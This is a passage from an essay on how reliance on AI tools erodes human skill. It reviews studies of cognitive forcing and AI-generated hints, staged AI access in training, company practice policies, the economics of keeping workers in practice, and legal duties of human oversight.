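Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people follow the AI less when it was right. The averages imply that, with forcing, people picked the right ingredient in about 67% of the meals the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who saw explanations at once. That gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing works less well as AI becomes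 more accurate. At the same rates, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. People who liked and trusted their version more did worse when the AI was wrong. That is a problem for companies that sell AI tools, because customers may prefer a rival's product that doesn't slow them down.

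Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three forcing measures reduced the bias caused by AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, starting alone worked well when people had 30 minutes but badly when they had ten. Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored no higher when they answered first than when they saw the AI's opinion first.

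Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) had medical students form their own judgement before they saw AI-written notes. The AI had no effect on the quality of the students' notes, and the researchers suspect this order was the reason. If so, forming a judgement first protected the students from the AI's mistakes but also kept them from learning much from its strengths.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't test people afterwards on new cases without AI. Committing to an answer first should preserve skill, since the person does the task every time. But an analyst who makes a complete forecast before opening the AI's saves no time. Under the lighter proposal in the BMJ opinion piece, a doctor starts with a first thought that may be awkward, partial and wrong. That takes a minute or two, but nobody knows whether so little practice is enough.

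### Questions and hints

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested software that questions people about the AI's work. In five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, 214 people saw an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps of the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed. A third group did both, and a control group got no questions.

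According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The group that answered them accepted faulty work significantly less often than the group with the what-if questions, but not significantly less often than the control group. In a second analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, this group's odds of giving correct feedback were less than half of the control group's, which contradicts the unadjusted figures, where it was the most accurate. The same analysis reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors. A mix-up in how the researchers coded right and wrong answers would explain both reversals, and would mean that the questions helped.

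People also dropped out of the groups at different rates. Ghosh and colleagues assigned participants to the groups in turn, yet 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the group with questions about assumptions. If the people who quit were those who disliked thinking hard, those who stayed would look careful even if the questions had no effect.

An AI can also withhold part of its answer. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Developers should therefore make answers easy to check if they want to reduce errors now, but people have to do some of the hard work themselves to keep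 their skills, so a design that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

The best evidence that a safeguard can preserve skill comes from the guided mathematics tutor, whose users did as well on a later exam as students without AI. Ghosh and colleagues also mention research in which explanations comparing the AI's choice with a plausible alternative supported longer-term learning in some cases, without lowering accuracy.

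Eric So, the MIT professor whose talk Stackpole reports, advises people to prompt an ordinary chatbot to act as a tutor that doesn't give answers. But the user can undo this with one more message. Poulidis's chess players knew they were asking for too much help and did it anyway, so a limit that someone else sets may work better than one users set themselves.

### Unaided cases, staged access and Shell's rule

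In an interview with the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), a medical educator argues that trainees should learn to write patients' notes before using software that writes them, and should list possible diagnoses themselves before seeing an AI's list. *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to protect practice without AI in medical training, and how to assess learners who always have AI at hand. Ophthalmology Times reports a proposal, modelled on flight safety, that hospitals measure how clinicians perform without AI and set a minimum amount of unaided practice after introducing AI.

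These proposals rest on experience in teaching and flying rather than on trials of the rules. Huang and Vishnoi's model gives some support for staged access, because in it a beginner can safely delegate less than an expert. It also suggests that trainees should get access when they reach a certain level of skill rather than after a fixed number of cases, which would be too many for some and too few for others. A medical school could test staged access by randomly assigning trainees to get AI in either their first or second year, then examining them all without AI at the end of the third.

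Some companies already have such rules. *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026) describes how the energy company Shell changed its training for junior staff, who must now frame the problem, test the assumptions and produce a baseline analysis alone before they use AI to refine it. Goel and colleagues report that, in early results, the juniors asked better questions, gave clearer reasons for decisions and moved faster toward independent work. The paper gives no figures and mentions no comparison group, so the juniors may have improved just because they gained experience. Goel and colleagues work for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on such problems.

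Other companies set aside time without AI. An Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month, and an American telecommunications company is introducing a yearly three-day contest in which teams build working prototypes without AI. Even a full day each month would be only about 5% of working time, and three days a year is just over 1%. In Park and colleagues' simulation, doing even a fifth of tasks without AI did not prevent a large loss of skill. The bank's sessions consist of case studies, team reviews and briefings, which may not give staff practice in the tasks they would have to take over from AI.

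Goel and colleagues also surveyed 70 senior executives. Half said they already saw deskilling in their organisations, and more than 60% expected it to become a serious threat within three to five years. Only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or targeted measures against it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. The survey recorded executives' impressions and did not test anyone's skill. One executive blamed speed for the lack of discussion in teams, saying that "winning at speed eliminates good debate."

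### When practice pays for itself

A company might do nothing even if it believes the threat is real, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI produces 0.9 units of output per task when it works. A worker who stays in practice produces 0.6 alone, but only 0.3 if she never practises. Assume doing 10% of the tasks herself is enough to keep her at 0.6.

Each task she does for practice costs 0.3 units, because the AI would have produced 0.9. Spread over all tasks, that is 0.03 whenever the AI works. When the AI fails, she does everything herself and produces 0.3 more than she would have without practice. If $\pi$ is the chance that the AI fails, practice pays when

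$$0.3\,\pi > 0.03\,(1-\pi)$$

which means when $\pi$ is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Better reliability therefore removes the firm's private reason to keep the worker in practice, though costly enough failures can restore it. The last column shows how many times more valuable output must be during a failure than on an ordinary day for practice to break even.

| AI fails | Average cost of practice | Average gain | Net result | Break-even value of output during a failure |
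|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.024 | 0.060 | +0.036 | 0.4 times normal |
| 5% | 0.029 | 0.015 | −0.014 | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.003 | −0.027 | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 0.030 | 0.0003 | −0.030 | 100 times |

A drinks company that can postpone its forecast for a day loses little in an outage, so its output during the outage is worth no more than usual. For an airline or an intensive-care unit, output during an outage may be worth far more than 100 times its usual value.

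The 9% threshold depends on assumptions that a firm can partly change. If 2% of the tasks gave the worker enough practice, the threshold would fall to about 2%. If she had an even chance of leaving for a rival before the AI next failed, it would rise to about 17%, because the firm would expect only half the benefit. It would also be about 17% for a manager who gives future output half the weight of present output.

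The example also leaves out anything the worker adds while the AI works. If practice makes her better at spotting errors in the other 90% of tasks, a gain of just 0.034 units per task is enough to make practice worthwhile, even if the AI never breaks down. Her contribution to the AI's work may therefore protect her skill better than the need for a fallback does, but only while she can still improve that work.

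### Who pays when rivals do not

In the example, a firm that keeps its worker in practice produces 0.87 units per task while the AI works, and a rival that doesn't produces 0.90. Customers see that the first firm is about 3% less productive, but they may not see the benefit of the practice for years. A profitable company such as Shell can absorb that difference, and may gain overall if the practice helps it attract recruits. A firm with thin margins may go out of business before the AI fails and the worker's skills are needed.

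Workers could pay by accepting lower wages while they learn, as Becker's analysis suggests, but beginners often have little money to spare. Customers could pay if they could check what they were buying. For example, the drinks company could require its forecasting supplier to produce one supervised forecast a year without AI, and pay it a little more if it does this well. Few customers are likely to go to this trouble unless a failure would hurt them badly.

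Insurers have a clearer interest in the outcome. Suppose the AI fails 1% of the time and output during a failure is worth 50 times its normal value. Practice then prevents average losses of 0.15 units per task at a cost of 0.03. But if the firm is insured against those losses, the saving goes to the insurer, and the firm again has no reason to pay for practice. The insurer could solve this by charging less to firms whose staff do well in unaided tests. It would need records of failures to set the price, and these are scarce when failures are rare. One faulty AI could also cause claims from hundreds of clients on the same day.

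A profession can spread the burden of staying in practice across its members by making it a condition of the licence, much as US regulators require airline pilots to practise flying by hand. Radiologists might have to pass a test without AI every few years. But demand forecasters don't need a licence, and a licensing rule doesn't apply abroad. Professions may also set requirements stricter than needed for safety, because making entry harder keeps their members' pay high.

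The state can impose a similar rule on firms or pay for the practice. Public money is easiest to justify when many organisations depend on the same AI, because if that AI fails, a firm can't count on borrowing experts from other firms that need them too. Public money may also be the only realistic way to fund training for beginners, since rivals can hire them away later.

### Legal duties to keep a person involved

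The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including systems used in hiring. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

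On paper, these duties require more than a signature. But competence in overseeing a system can mean knowing how it works and when to stop it, without being able to do its job. The duties don't require anyone to practise the task without the AI or to measure whether they still can. A recruiter could complete a course on the system's weaknesses and still lose the ability to judge an application that no software has ranked.

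California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same difficulty more sharply. Suppose a manager confirms 50 AI recommendations in ten minutes. A person has taken part in every decision, but at 12 seconds each, has probably changed none of them. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several fields, describes how organisations that pursue short-term efficiency can reduce people to clicking buttons, and how researchers who face more AI output than they can evaluate may begin to rubber-stamp it. Competition gives firms a reason to spend as little as they can on meeting a requirement to involve people.

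Even a signature has some value, because an employee who loses her job can complain to a named manager, and a manager who is liable for the decision has a reason to look at it. Such a ban isn't meant to preserve managers' skill, so it would be unfair to judge it only by that. Rodman and colleagues argue that accountability, not AI's capability, should govern how AI enters medical training. Accountability does less good if the person who signs can't recognise a bad decision, because she then takes the blame for errors she couldn't have prevented.

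An inspector could test whether people can check an AI's work, rather than just sign off on it, by inserting cases in which the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Counting how often people overrule the AI would be a poorer test, since they could pass by rejecting a few recommendations at random. Some employers already do something similar to the first test. Goel and colleagues describe "failure drills", in which trainers show staff invented facts and odd answers from an AI to see how they react. At CNIL, France's data protection authority, managers assess whether employees can challenge AI output as well as use it. Both methods test how people judge an AI's work, so an employer would still need to set tasks without AI to find out whether people could do that work themselves.

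### The case against keeping people in practice

The simplest objection is that practice reduces output every day to insure against something that may never happen. With an AI that fails 0.1% of the time and failures that cost no more than usual, the firm in the example gives up about 3% of its output for almost no benefit. It could instead buy a second AI from another developer as a backup, which would be cheaper than a human fallback if the two systems fail independently. However, systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

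A more serious objection is that practice can harm the people being served. If an AI diagnoses better than a doctor, each patient she diagnoses alone for practice gets worse care so that later patients can benefit. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this, and hospitals could use them where they are close enough to the real work. They are harder to build for work such as negotiating a contract or breaking bad news to a family. Forcing people to think before they see the AI's advice can do similar harm if it makes them reject good advice more often.

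Staged access may also hurt the beginners it is meant to help. The less skilled customer-support agents seem to have learned from their AI, and Talwalkar and colleagues think AI-written notes could help weaker students in particular to write better notes of their own. A rule that makes beginners wait would keep them from relying too much on AI, but it would also keep them from learning from it. AI that gives hints or worked examples from the first day might serve them better than no AI.

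Finally, some skills are no longer worth keeping, such as Caosun and Aral's examples of data entry and standard letters. An analyst who spends an hour adding up columns by hand could have used that hour to learn how to question suppliers. Rules tend to protect the skills that mattered when the rules were written, and the people who have those skills will defend the rules.

This objection is strongest for skills that people can relearn when needed. If an analyst could recover a forgotten method in a week and her company could wait a week for its forecast, monthly practice would be a waste. But a surgeon whose AI fails during an operation can't stop to relearn a skill. Firms and regulators could compare how long a skill takes to relearn with how long the work can wait, and pay for practice only where relearning takes longer and the delay would do significant harm. They would also have to check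 that someone who can teach the skill is still available.
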